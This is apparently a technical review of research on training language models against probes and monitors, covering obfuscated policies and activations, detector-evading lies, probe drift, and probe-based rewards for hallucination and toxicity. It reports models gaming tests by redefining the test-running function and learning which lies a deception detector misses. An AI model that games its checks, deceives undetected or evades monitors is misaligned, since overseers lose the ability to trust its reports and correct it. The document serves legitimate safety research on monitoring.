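The model's weights affect J twice. They determine how likely each text is, and they determine the activations from which the probe computes s(y). The product rule therefore gives two terms, and since ∇π(y) = π(y) × ∇log π(y), we can write both as averages over the texts that the model produces:

∇J = average of [(r(y) − c × s(y)) × ∇log π(y)] − c × average of [∇s(y)]

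*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the general form of this result. The first term makes texts with a high total reward more likely. The second changes the activations so that the same text gets a lower probe score.

Standard policy-gradient training computes only the first term, because it treats the reward as a fixed number and does not trace how it depends on the weights. Suppose a model always writes the same cheating program, with a probe score of 0.9. The first term is zero because the model never produces any other text that training could make more likely. The second term would still lower the score without changing the program. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore expect a probe penalty to encourage obfuscated policies but not obfuscated activations, and they report that their experiments support this.

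### A batch of four programs

Training compares several answers to the same task, then raises the probability of those with above-average reward and lowers the probability of the rest. Here are four programs with invented scores.

| Program | Task reward | Probe score | Total reward, c = 1 | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, works | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| Honest, fails | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
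| Cheats, probe fires | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Cheats, probe does not fire | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.3 |

Training with the penalty makes the third program less likely, as intended, but it also makes the fourth more likely, even though the fourth cheats just as much. If the task is too hard for the model to solve honestly, the first program never appears and training favours only the fourth.

A larger c can help because the fourth program, the undetected cheat, still scores a little higher than the honest ones. Once c exceeds 5, an honest failure earns more than the cheat. If the cheat scored 0.1, like the honest programs, no value of c would make a difference.

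The KL penalty helps in another way, by making it costly to turn a rare behaviour into a common one. If the penalty has weight β, the policy with the highest reward after the KL penalty gives each text a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(total reward ÷ β)

Suppose that the original model fails honestly 99.9% of the time on a hard task and writes the undetected cheat 0.1% of the time. The formula then gives these rates of cheating:

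| c | β | Cheating after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5% |

Tripling the probe penalty has the same effect here as doubling the KL penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same tendency in real training, where high enough values of both penalties could produce honest policies. But a high β also holds back useful changes, such as learning to solve the task.

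### Lies that a detector misses

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) lets us examine the first term alone. Its dataset contains about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one example, an app has recommended adult content to children, and a finance chief asks the app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply reports the recommendations, and the deceptive one denies them.

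They trained a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 5% of the data, then used it to help label the rest. An undetected lie scored 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1. These scores represent reviewers who like a pleasant lie unless an alarm makes them look more closely. The labels ranked an undetected lie above the truth about 73% of the time. For a detected lie, their formula gives about 12%, although the paper reports 5%.

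The probe read activations from the original model, not the model being trained, so its score for a given text could not change. This made the second term of the gradient zero by design, and the model being trained could evade the probe only by changing the text it wrote.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. GRPO has the model write several replies to each question and reinforces the better ones. DPO trains the model on fixed pairs of replies, without having it write its own. The table lists three of the trained models.

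| Method | Lies the detector caught | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose sharply to over 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies. The reward values show that the model was not simply gambling. If the detector catches a share p of lies, a model that ignores the detector earns an average of

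−1 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − 3p

per lie. This is less than the 1 it would earn for the truth whenever p is above a third. At 57%, indiscriminate lying would earn 0.29, so the model must have learned which lies the detector missed. DPO gives it little opportunity to learn this, since it sees only one deceptive reply to each question.

The KL penalty mattered much more with a detector that caught about 70% of lies than with one that caught about 90%. With the weaker detector, roughly 90% of the replies were undetected lies when the penalty's weight, β, was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β increased.

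The detector still scored many of the dishonest model's lies well above truthful replies, though most lies fell just below the threshold used in training. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, a strong KL penalty and a separate monitor that is not used for labelling.

### Probes that go stale without a penalty

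The most important result in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al.) is that obfuscated activations, the other kind of obfuscation, arose from representation drift during reinforcement learning, whether or not the reward included the probe. Training on the coding tasks alone was enough to make the probe miss deception.

Keeping a probe out of training protects it from one source of error but not from drift. A repair or upgrade that had nothing to do with the probe can make it out of date before the developer uses it, even if it was reserved for a held-out check.

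An example shows how this can happen without any loss of information. Suppose activations consist of two numbers, deceptive texts produce (2, 0) and honest ones (−2, 0), and the probe reads the first number. If training rotates the activations by 60 degrees, the probe's scores shrink from 2 and −2 to 1 and −1. At 90 degrees both scores are 0, and the probe does no better than guessing. The activations for the two kinds of text are still as far apart as before, and a new probe that reads the second number would separate them perfectly.

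Other studies differ on how fast drift happens. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a fixed set of interpretable features during ordinary reinforcement learning. The share of features active in both the original and trained models, out of all those active in either, fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716. The changes were larger near the output than in early layers. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe performance fell nearly to chance within 1,500 steps of further training. Undoing a rotation recovered about half of the lost performance, and a more general realignment let the probes read what the model stored again.

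On the other hand, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes can survive such changes. It also cites work in which probes trained on base models often transferred to versions trained to follow instructions. Drift is not a reason to assume that an old probe has failed, but a developer has to measure whether it still works, because neither the absence of a penalty nor a low score can show that it does.

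A low score might also occur because training on many successful cheats has changed what the model treats as deceptive, not just how it encodes deception. The score would then be accurate, since the model no longer represents the cheat as a deception, but the probe would be useless for finding cheats. A fresh probe trained on labelled examples of cheating could work in either case, so its success would not show which change had occurred. Asking the model before and after training whether programs that cheat this way are deceptive would provide some evidence.

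### Leetcode problems with replaceable tests

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) measured drift in a similar setting and reached a different conclusion about its cause. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 medium and hard problems from Leetcode, a programming practice website. The model answered without a chain of thought. It earned a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing the tests.

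The flaw was that a program could replace the function that ran the tests by defining its own version. Wong and colleagues counted an answer as cheating if it passed its own tests but failed the real ones, which gave them a reliable check that did not depend on any probe. The model started cheating without prompts, fine-tuning or length penalties to induce it. They say some earlier set-ups, including that of Taufeeque and colleagues, required such measures. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, and without a monitor the model ended up cheating in all ten runs.

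They trained their general deception probe on part of the data that Taufeeque and colleagues had used. On the coding task its AUC was 0.84, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen cheating answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the threshold they used, the probe caught 51% of cheats and wrongly flagged about 10% of other answers. Each flag deducted 3 points from the model's reward, the same number it earned for passing the tests.

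Most runs still learned to cheat, and the final models solved slightly fewer problems than the original. To find out why, Wong and colleagues used a measure of drift from *The Obfuscation Atlas*:

drift = probe score on the trained model − probe score on the original model, for the same text

If a cheat scores 0.4 on the trained model and 0.7 on the original, the drift is −0.3. The 0.7 measures how suspicious the text itself is. In runs with the probe penalty, the text first changed in ways that lowered the score, and drift appeared only after cheating had become common. A developer who examined only the final model would see both effects together and could easily miss which came first.

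They then tried other ways to use a probe:

| Use of the probe | Average drift | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| General probe, penalty | −0.24 | Most runs cheated |
| Task-specific probe, same seeds | 0.00 | No run cheated |
| Task-specific probe, new seeds | −0.32 | Little cheating |
| General probe, screening | None | Some runs cheated |
| Runs that collapsed under a probe penalty | −0.62 | Stopped attempting the task |

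Wong and colleagues trained the task-specific probe, which had an AUC of 0.98, on cheats from three unmonitored runs. "Same seeds" means that they repeated those runs with the probe penalty switched on. They used an easier set of problems for these experiments, which by itself makes cheating less common, so the probe may not explain all of the reduction in cheating.

The result for new seeds matters most for explanations. The model behaved well, but its activations drifted at least as much as in the runs where the model cheated. The probe may therefore have become unreliable on the repaired model even though the repair worked, so good behaviour is not enough to show that a probe still works. In another run, a very sensitive general probe at first flagged about 60% of answers, although none of them involved cheating. By the end, drift of about −0.2 had helped to remove nearly all of these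 false alarms, which shows that drift can occur without misbehaviour.

### Does the penalty cause drift?

Contrary to Taufeeque and colleagues, Wong and colleagues conclude from three findings that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to encourage drift. First, drift tended to be larger when the penalty made up more of the reward, though the correlation was weak (r = −0.24). Second, drift was concentrated at layer 22, which the probe monitored, with some at layer 18, none at layer 9 and a slight change in the opposite direction at layers 27 and 35. Third, there was no drift under screening, which drops flagged answers from training instead of penalising them.

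The evidence from the layers is weaker than it looks. Wong and colleagues monitored layer 22 because the probe worked best there, so a general change in how the model represents cheating could also be most visible at that layer. A better test would be to monitor layer 18 instead and check whether the largest drift moves there.

The screening result is more persuasive, since some of those runs cheated without any drift, but it need not contradict the mathematics. The first term of the gradient pushes the model away from flagged texts, and weakening the activations that the probe reads may be the easiest way to make those texts less likely. Drift would then be a side effect of changing the text, and screening would avoid this drift because it never pushes the model away from flagged answers. The reinforced texts alone could also cause drift. One can test this by training a fresh copy of the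 original model to imitate those texts, with no probe or reward, and measuring how far its activations move.

### Accuracy before training and during it

A probe's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked as a penalty. Wong and colleagues showed this with artificial monitors that knew the right answer but gave the wrong verdict at random. With a 90% accurate monitor, a cheat earns on average

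3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt, which succeeds about 35% of the time, earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work therefore earns more. At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives cheating the higher reward, 1.4 against 0.65, but a monitor with that accuracy still did at least as well as the real probe and a language model acting as judge. A model can learn to exploit errors that follow a pattern, but not random ones.

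Using a second monitor of the same kind did not solve the problem. In three runs that penalised the model according to one judge's verdicts, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. On the same answers, the accuracy of three other judges that had played no part in training fell by 30 to 34 points. These judges shared many of the first judge's weaknesses, but the real tests of the code did not.

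A stronger penalty reduced cheating (r = −0.65), in line with *The Obfuscation Atlas*. But when Wong and colleagues doubled the weight and made the penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that the probe did not flag. With screening, four of ten runs ended up cheating even when the labels were perfect, because some answers replaced the tests but also solved the problem. These did not count as cheats, so they stayed in training and reinforced the habit of replacing tests.

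Models cheated less on easier problems, since honest work then earned reward more often. Without any monitor, 60% of runs cheated on the easiest set, compared with 100% on the hardest. Wong and colleagues also tested a second setting, where a model gave medical advice and earned partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. Using the general probe as a simple penalty made no difference there. Combining easier problems with screening and a lower threshold reduced such agreement by 22.4 percentage points, to about the rate of a model trained without the flawed reward, but the probe wrongly flagged 48% of acceptable answers. They stress that no method removed cheating entirely without some loss of performance, and they tested only one small model.

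### Training through the probe

A developer can also include the term that policy-gradient training leaves out. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* does this by computing how each weight affects the probe's score and adjusting the weights to lower that score. The text is fixed at that point, so the training acts directly on the activations.

Harmful behaviour persisted when the probe stayed unchanged, as expected from the mathematics. The activations for harmful and harmless text had moved in the same direction, which took the harmful ones across the probe's threshold. Such a shift leaves the AUC unchanged because it does not alter which texts score higher. A developer who tracked only the AUC would not notice that the probe had stopped flagging harmful text.

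The researchers got much better results when they refitted the probe after every update. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several, and its general abilities did not decline. In the experiments on harmful requests, the refitted probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees from their original direction, enough to make the original probe useless in the two-number example above.

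After training, fresh probes still detected dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 and harmfulness with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the values for the original models. But these figures come from text similar to the probes' training examples. On the questions used to measure honesty, fresh probes reached only 0.69 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 before training, so they were not reliable on those questions before or after training.

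Each refit used the same labelled texts as the first probe, with activations from the updated model. This corrects for drift in how the model encodes those texts, but it does not teach the probe to recognise deceptive text unlike any of the original examples, which is the kind that a policy-gradient penalty favours. To cover such text, the developer needs new examples from the trained model and a way to label them without relying on the probe.

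## Rewarding language models with probes for hallucination and toxicity

Developers can also build a reward around a probe's score instead of subtracting the score from the reward for another task. The model then gains nothing from the bad behaviour unless the probe makes a mistake. Researchers have tried this for false statements and a similar method for toxic language. In both cases, most of the probes still worked when the researchers retested them after training.

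### From a flagged claim to a reward

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Rewarding a model for accuracy is slow and expensive because checking facts requires web searches. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of this checking with probes.

The researchers had Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, write long answers to about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out about 65 checkable claims per answer, searched the web for each one and found about 23% unsupported. They trained four probes on Gemini's labels. One locates claims, one estimates whether a claim is false, and the other two evaluate corrections and retractions.

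Training then repeats these steps:

1. The model writes an answer, and the probes flag each claim that they rate at least 70% likely to be false.
2. In a separate context, a prompt tells the model that a grader has flagged the claim. The model chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short continuation that does so.
3. The original model, acting as a judge, checks that the continuation is readable and names the specific error.
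4. If the continuation passes, the correction or retraction probe estimates the probability that it resolves the error. This estimate is the basis of the reward.

Unreadable text earns −0.2. Vague text earns 0, and so does maintaining the claim. A correction can earn up to 0.95, but a retraction only about 0.62, because retractions are easier to write and less useful. The program also subtracts a number, λ, from the retraction probe's estimate and updates it as training proceeds:

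new λ = old λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

If 60% of continuations are retractions, λ rises by 0.04, which makes retracting less rewarding. At first, the model mostly retracted, which is easier than correcting. Of the hallucinations that the probes caught, it correctly retracted about 50% and corrected 3% after 60 training steps. After 360 steps, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

### Scoring with a frozen copy

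The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text, not the activations of the model in training. Training can therefore raise the score only by changing the text, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiments with a lie detector.

Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, stresses that the gradient cannot flow through the probes. Standard policy-gradient training already excludes that path, as in the coding experiments. The frozen copy adds protection from representation drift, which could otherwise change the reward for the same text.

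Goodfire also concludes that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment could not test this, because changing the model's representations earned no reward. It did test whether the model would learn to write better corrections or text that fools the probes. Frozen scoring does not rule out the second outcome, since Cundy and Gleave's model learned to tell the lies that a weak detector missed.

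### How much of the 58% comes from training

Prasad and colleagues report a 58% fall in hallucinations, but that figure is for the trained model with the probes still running as it answers. When a probe flags a claim, the model inserts a correction or retraction and then continues its answer. The table separates the effect of training from the effect of running the probes, using averages over three runs. Its counts exclude errors the model fixed and include correct claims it wrongly retracted or changed.

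| Set-up | Hallucinations per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, no probes | 15.8 | 10% |
| Original model with probes | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model with probes | 7.6 | 57% |
| Trained model with probes, best of 32 attempts | 7.4 | 58% |

A developer who deployed the trained model without the probes could therefore expect a reduction of about 10%. Running the probes on the untrained model gave a reduction three times as large. Training and the probes work better together, since training added 26 points to the reduction when the probes were running.

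Of the 58-point benefit, 35 points come from inserting the corrections into the answer, which makes the model less likely to build later claims on an error. But inserting the untrained model's corrections already gave about 25 points.

As an alternative to reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model directly on the continuations collected to train the reward probes. In a single run, this reduced hallucinations by 39% with the detection probes running and not at all without them.

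### The probes after training

The probes that detect hallucinations caught 62% of them using the original model's activations and 61% using the trained model's. When the model inserted corrections into its answers, however, the figure fell from 62% to 56%. Drift might have caused this drop, or the hallucinations that were easiest to detect might have disappeared. Running the probes on both models' activations for the same text would distinguish these explanations.

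Prasad and colleagues compared how well the reward probes, which training directly optimised against, worked on activations from the trained model and from the frozen copy. The trained model generated 32 continuations for each flagged claim, and the probes helped to choose the best. The chosen continuation resolved the error 55.3% of the time when the probes used the trained model's activations and 55.5% when they used the frozen copy's.

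This is encouraging, but the test could not have shown much of a decline. The trained model succeeded 52.2% of the time with a single continuation, without choosing among 32, so even a useless probe might have lowered success by only about three points. On the original model, choosing among 32 raised success from 17% to 31%. A more sensitive test would measure each reward probe's AUC on the trained model's continuations, against new verdicts from a fact-checker.

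The probes wrongly flagged about one correct claim per answer. The original model maintained these claims 29% to 44% of the time, but the trained model almost never did, because maintaining a flagged claim always earned a reward of 0. A retraction from the trained model is therefore evidence that a probe fired, but not necessarily that the model has reason to doubt the claim. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction or retraction disrupted the rest of the text. In one, the model denied knowing the court case it was explaining, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

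The model does not seem to have reduced its errors by becoming vague. It made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original model (63.4 compared with 63.6), and Gemini preferred its answers in 50.9% of comparisons between the two.

Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also judged the final results, so the main check is not fully independent. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false correction, the probes will learn to reward it, the model will learn to write it, and the evaluation will count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by checking more than 500 random examples by hand during the project, and using a different fact-checker would reduce it further. All of the researchers work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, so replication by another group would be especially valuable.

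The quality of the probes seems to have mattered. Choosing the best of 256 continuations from the original model succeeded 34% of the time when the probes scored them, but only 22% when Gemma rated them itself, in words, from 1 to 10. In an earlier version of the project, training Gemma on its own ratings made it hallucinate more.

### Toxicity probes in two kinds of training

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two ways of training on a probe. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, reply to toxic comments from online discussions. They trained each linear probe on 500 replies, labeled by a separate toxicity classifier that reads only the text.

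Their first method was DPO. The original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and the probe's scores determined which reply to prefer and which to reject. DPO then minimises

loss = −log sigmoid(0.1 × (a − b))

where a is how much the log probability of the preferred reply has risen since the start of training, and b is the same for the rejected reply. The probe does not appear in this formula. It scored the replies once, before training, so later changes in the model's activations could not affect the score.

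The other method, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to predict 10,000 toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity estimate to the loss. Here the gradient does flow through the probe. Because the comments are fixed, the model can lower the penalty only by representing the same toxic text differently.

The next table shows the share of toxic replies after training and the AUC of three kinds of probe: those used in training, those held out from training, and new ones fitted to the trained model. The original model gave toxic replies 22% to 23% of the time.

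| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

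Toxicity remained easy to detect after DPO with probes. It also remained detectable after fine-tuning with a penalty from the probes, where the AUC of the training probes was only 0.02 to 0.03 lower than without the penalty. But the penalty did little to prevent toxic behaviour, since the model still became much more toxic than before fine-tuning.

These figures are noisy. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies. Fine-tuning without a probe gave 38% in one experiment and 40% in another. Even the fall from 23% to 14% is less than twice its standard error.

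### Why toxicity stayed detectable

Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with probes preserves detectability because the model has to distinguish preferred from rejected replies, which favors keeping the features that the probe reads, but they did not test this. Their explanation is weakened by the results for DPO with the text classifier, which uses the same formula and also requires the model to distinguish toxic from less toxic replies, yet made the probes less accurate.

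The low AUC after training with the classifier may instead be due to errors in the classifier's labels, since the same classifier chose the training pairs and supplied the labels for measuring AUC. If the model learned to write toxic replies that the classifier misses, a probe that correctly flagged them would get a lower AUC, and the 11% toxicity rate would be too low. Human labels for a sample of replies would show whether the probes or the classifier had become less accurate.

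Wehner and Fritz believe that the penalty used in fine-tuning lowered the scores of toxic and harmless replies alike, which would not change the AUC. The share of toxic replies still scoring above the old threshold would show whether this happened.

They also conclude that retraining probes after optimisation recovers high accuracy. Their figures support this only for fine-tuning with one probe, where the old probe had an AUC of 0.942 and new ones had 0.973. Retrained probes were no better than held-out ones after DPO, and worse after DPO with the classifier. Retraining did no harm in most cases, but the probes had lost little accuracy for it to recover.

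### Steering and reward shaping in post-training

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, June 2026), also from Goodfire, tested a related tool after training. The researchers found that DPO on Dolci, a widely used public dataset, made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. They tried several ways to prevent this, using directions in the models' activations that correspond to refusal.

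One way was steering, which adds such a direction to the activations during training. After training, the researchers added the original refusal direction to the model at different strengths and measured how often it refused. The direction had less effect than before. Recomputing it from the trained model recovered some of the lost effect, but not all. Drift can therefore explain the part of the loss that recomputing corrects, but training also seems to have weakened the direction's influence on behaviour.

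Bhalla and colleagues first steered the model towards refusal while it learned from the preferred replies, some of which complied with harmful requests. The data therefore conflicted with the steering, and they suggest that the model learned to counteract the steering. When they steered on the rejected replies instead, the refusal direction remained more usable. Reward shaping, which adds or subtracts a concept's score in the reward, also preserved the direction better and most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests.

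A different problem appeared in their formatting experiments, where they trained probes for bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes, then used one probe at a time to discourage a single style. The linear probes had AUCs of about 0.95 to 1.00 on held-out examples, but an objective check by text search showed that discouraging one style often reduced the others too. A probe labelled "bold" may therefore have been detecting decorated text in general. This didn't show up in its AUC, probably because the test compared text in each style with neutral text.

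### What separates these cases from the failures

The successful cases differ from the failures in what else training rewards.

| Case | Does training reward the fault? | Does the score use the changing activations? | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, feature rewards | No | No | Fewer hallucinations |
| Toxicity, DPO with probes | No | No | Probably less toxic |
| Toxicity, fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | More toxic |
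| Coding, general probe penalty | Yes | Yes | Most runs cheated |
| Lying, GRPO with a detector that caught 57% | Yes | No | 93% of replies deceptive |

The lying experiment shows that a frozen scorer is not enough when undetected lies earn more reward than the truth. In the hallucination experiment, false corrections did not have that advantage. Good behaviour was also easy to find, since 69% of the original model's attempts to retract a false claim were correct. In the coding experiments, most honest attempts failed, while cheating reliably earned the full reward.

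These cases differ in many other ways, including the accuracy of the probes and the length of training, so the table cannot show how much each factor contributed. Repeating the hallucination experiment with the reward probes on the model being trained would isolate the effect of the frozen copy. Adding a reward for confident, uncorrected answers would test whether the method still works when hallucinating can increase the model's reward.

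In both successful cases, the researchers kept the same probes throughout training, so fresh probes did not cause the good behaviour. Retraining the probes helps mainly with measuring the model after training, and only if the labels are sound. New hallucination probes trained on Gemini's verdicts, or new toxicity probes trained on the same text classifier's labels, would inherit any errors that the model had learned to exploit.

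## Training models to give faithful explanations

Some researchers make faithfulness the training goal and favour explanations that agree with the model's behaviour, instead of training the model to behave better and checking the explainer afterwards. How well this works depends on how they measure agreement and which version of the model they measure.

### Making a classifier easier to explain

An early method changed the model to suit the explainer. LIME's weighted sum is a poor description of a model whose output bends sharply near the example. Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, added a penalty for such bends:

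loss = prediction loss + γ × average of (model's output − best straight-line fit)²

To compute the second term, the program samples points around each training example and fits a straight line to the model's outputs there. The weight γ controls how strongly training favours a model whose outputs lie close to these lines.

On tabular data, the error of LIME's explanations fell by at least 25%. The penalty closely resembles LIME's calculation, so training directly reduced almost the same error that was later measured. But Plumb and colleagues also tested MAPLE, an explainer that learns from the data which examples count as neighbours and was not used in the penalty. On a dataset about deaths in hospital, LIME's error fell by about three-quarters and MAPLE's by about half, while accuracy stayed at about 83%. The gain therefore extended well beyond LIME, unlike much of the gain from penalising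 image classifiers for using the wrong features.

The method changed the model but not the explainers. It also does not account for which features the model should use. The delivery robot's original score, 0.8 × paint + 0.2 × number, is already linear, so the penalty would be zero and the robot would keep entering red doors.

### Explanations built by deleting words

Language models can explain their own answers in words, and developers can train them on examples of good explanations. The difficulty is finding examples that are true of the particular model. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built them by erasure. They blanked out each word of a text in turn and calculated

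influence of a word = probability of the model's answer − probability with the word blanked out

If "hate" has the most influence on the answer "negative", the model learns to name "hate" as the most important word. Doi and colleagues also trained models to explain an answer by rewriting the text with the most important word blanked out, or by replacing that word to reverse the answer.

They tested the trained models by editing a text as the explanation implied and checking whether the model's answer changed. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2, an open model, explanations that named one word in a sentiment task passed this test 12.0% of the time before training and 30.0% after. The score after training is close to the 34.2% of cases in which words found by erasure changed the original model's answer. Even that figure is low because many texts contain several words that support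 the same answer. Training on correct sentiment labels instead of explanations left the score at 12.6%.

Faithfulness improved in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and explanation style. The test uses the same kind of edit as the training data, but the gains partly carried over to other kinds of explanation. A model trained to name words also became better at rewriting sentences to reverse its answer. Word-naming explanations also became more faithful on unfamiliar tasks, by 4 to 7 percentage points for the larger model trained on sentiment, but the two rewriting styles transferred poorly.

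The score also rises if training makes the model's answers easier to change, so some of the improvement may not come from better explanations. After training, the larger model's rewritten sentences reversed its answer 59.5% of the time, although the examples it learned from had reversed the original model's answer only 43.5% of the time. Blanking out random words before and after training would show how much more easily the answers change. Training the smaller model to name words also lowered its accuracy on news topics from 75.0% to 53.2%.

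### Rewarding a model for naming what influenced it

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models with reinforcement learning instead of on example explanations. They inserted either a random word or a hint (such as a remark that the user's teacher believes the answer is C) into a question, and compared the model's answers with and without the insertion. An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise.

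The researchers measured faithfulness as the correlation between whether an insertion changed the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned it. If insertions change the answer to 50 of 100 questions, and the model mentions them in 40 of those cases and 10 of the other 50, the correlation is 0.6. A model that always or never mentions insertions gets no credit. The reward scored the same agreement one question at a time, so the measure was essentially the training signal.

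| Model and insertion | Familiar tasks, before | After | New tasks, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hint | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, hint | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Only the hints produced clear gains on new tasks. This may be because a model can follow a simple rule of mentioning the hint whenever its answer matches the one suggested. The model sees its answer before it writes the explanation, so it could apply this rule without knowing how it decided. No such rule is available for random words. Scoring a second model that reads the same question and answer would show how much of the correlation an outsider could achieve.

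Training on one type of insertion rarely helped with the other. The main exception was Llama, which scored 0.18 on random words after training on hints, up from 0.05. (The paper's text describes this transfer in the opposite direction from its table of results.)

A larger problem is that Cheah and colleagues used only the original model to work out which insertions mattered. Training can change which insertions matter, so a reward based on the original results may teach the model to describe how it behaved before training. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final test used the trained model's decisions or the original's. If it used the original's, an explanation could score highly even if it was no longer true of the trained model.

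### Testing whether explanations follow the model

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these two possibilities in *Introspective Coupling*. They asked Qwen3-8B each exam question with a hint and then without it. They used the two answers to write a correct explanation, which stated whether removing the hint would change the answer and what the new answer would be.

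They then trained the model to give these explanations when asked what would happen without the hint. A second term in the loss discouraged changes in its ordinary answers:

loss = explanation loss + λ × divergence from the original model's answers

Some answers changed anyway. The researchers therefore questioned the trained model again, with and without hints, and wrote a new set of correct explanations. For one question, the two sets might look like this:

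| Model | Answer with hint | Answer without hint | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | B | The answer would change to B |
| Trained | B | B | The answer would not change |

The trained model's explanations will match the first row if it has only memorised what it was taught, and the second row if they follow its behaviour, even though no training example came from that behaviour.

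On held-out questions, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour about 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time. When the two behaviours differed, the explanations matched the current one in 79% of cases. That share was 82% in a task about judging people's conduct and 63% in one about whether the model would refuse a request from a user with a particular role. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling, and they also found it in four other models with up to 32 billion parameters.

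To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to predict, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on explanations of the trained model's behaviour. The copy matched these explanations only 78.5% of the time, so the trained model described its own behaviour better than the copy did.

Without the second term in the loss, answers drifted much further and the explanations matched the original model better than the current one. Guo and colleagues suggest that the old explanations have to remain true often enough for the model to learn to connect what it reports with what it does. When they deliberately made some explanations wrong, coupling appeared if at least 70% were right, but not at 60%.

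That threshold is not a general rule. Explanations taken from Llama agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of questions, yet coupling persisted. The match with current behaviour did fall, to 69%. The experiment with wrong explanations used a higher learning rate than usual, and errors did much less harm at the usual rate. Higher learning rates also strengthened coupling even as the answers drifted further, which the hypothesis does not predict. With LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, coupling appeared only when that set was fairly large.

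Guo and colleagues found some evidence of how coupling works. They copied activations from one question into another, one layer and position at a time, and measured the effects on the answer and the explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the model trained with the second term, 0.53 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the original model. The explanation therefore seems to reuse some of the computation that produces the answer. This is the study's only measure that differs in kind from the training examples.

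### When other training changes the behaviour

For repairs, it matters more whether explanations also stay accurate when other training changes the model's behaviour. Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to invented science questions while training it to explain its answers to real ones. The model never received explanations for the invented questions, but it described its behaviour on them correctly 90.5% of the time, and 79.8% of the time on invented questions it had never seen. A model without this extra training predicted the new behaviour no better than chance.

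They also added more realistic training data, including warm, empathetic replies that make models more likely to agree with users, and direct refusals of harmful requests. In all four combinations they tried, the explanations matched the changed behaviour better than the original behaviour.

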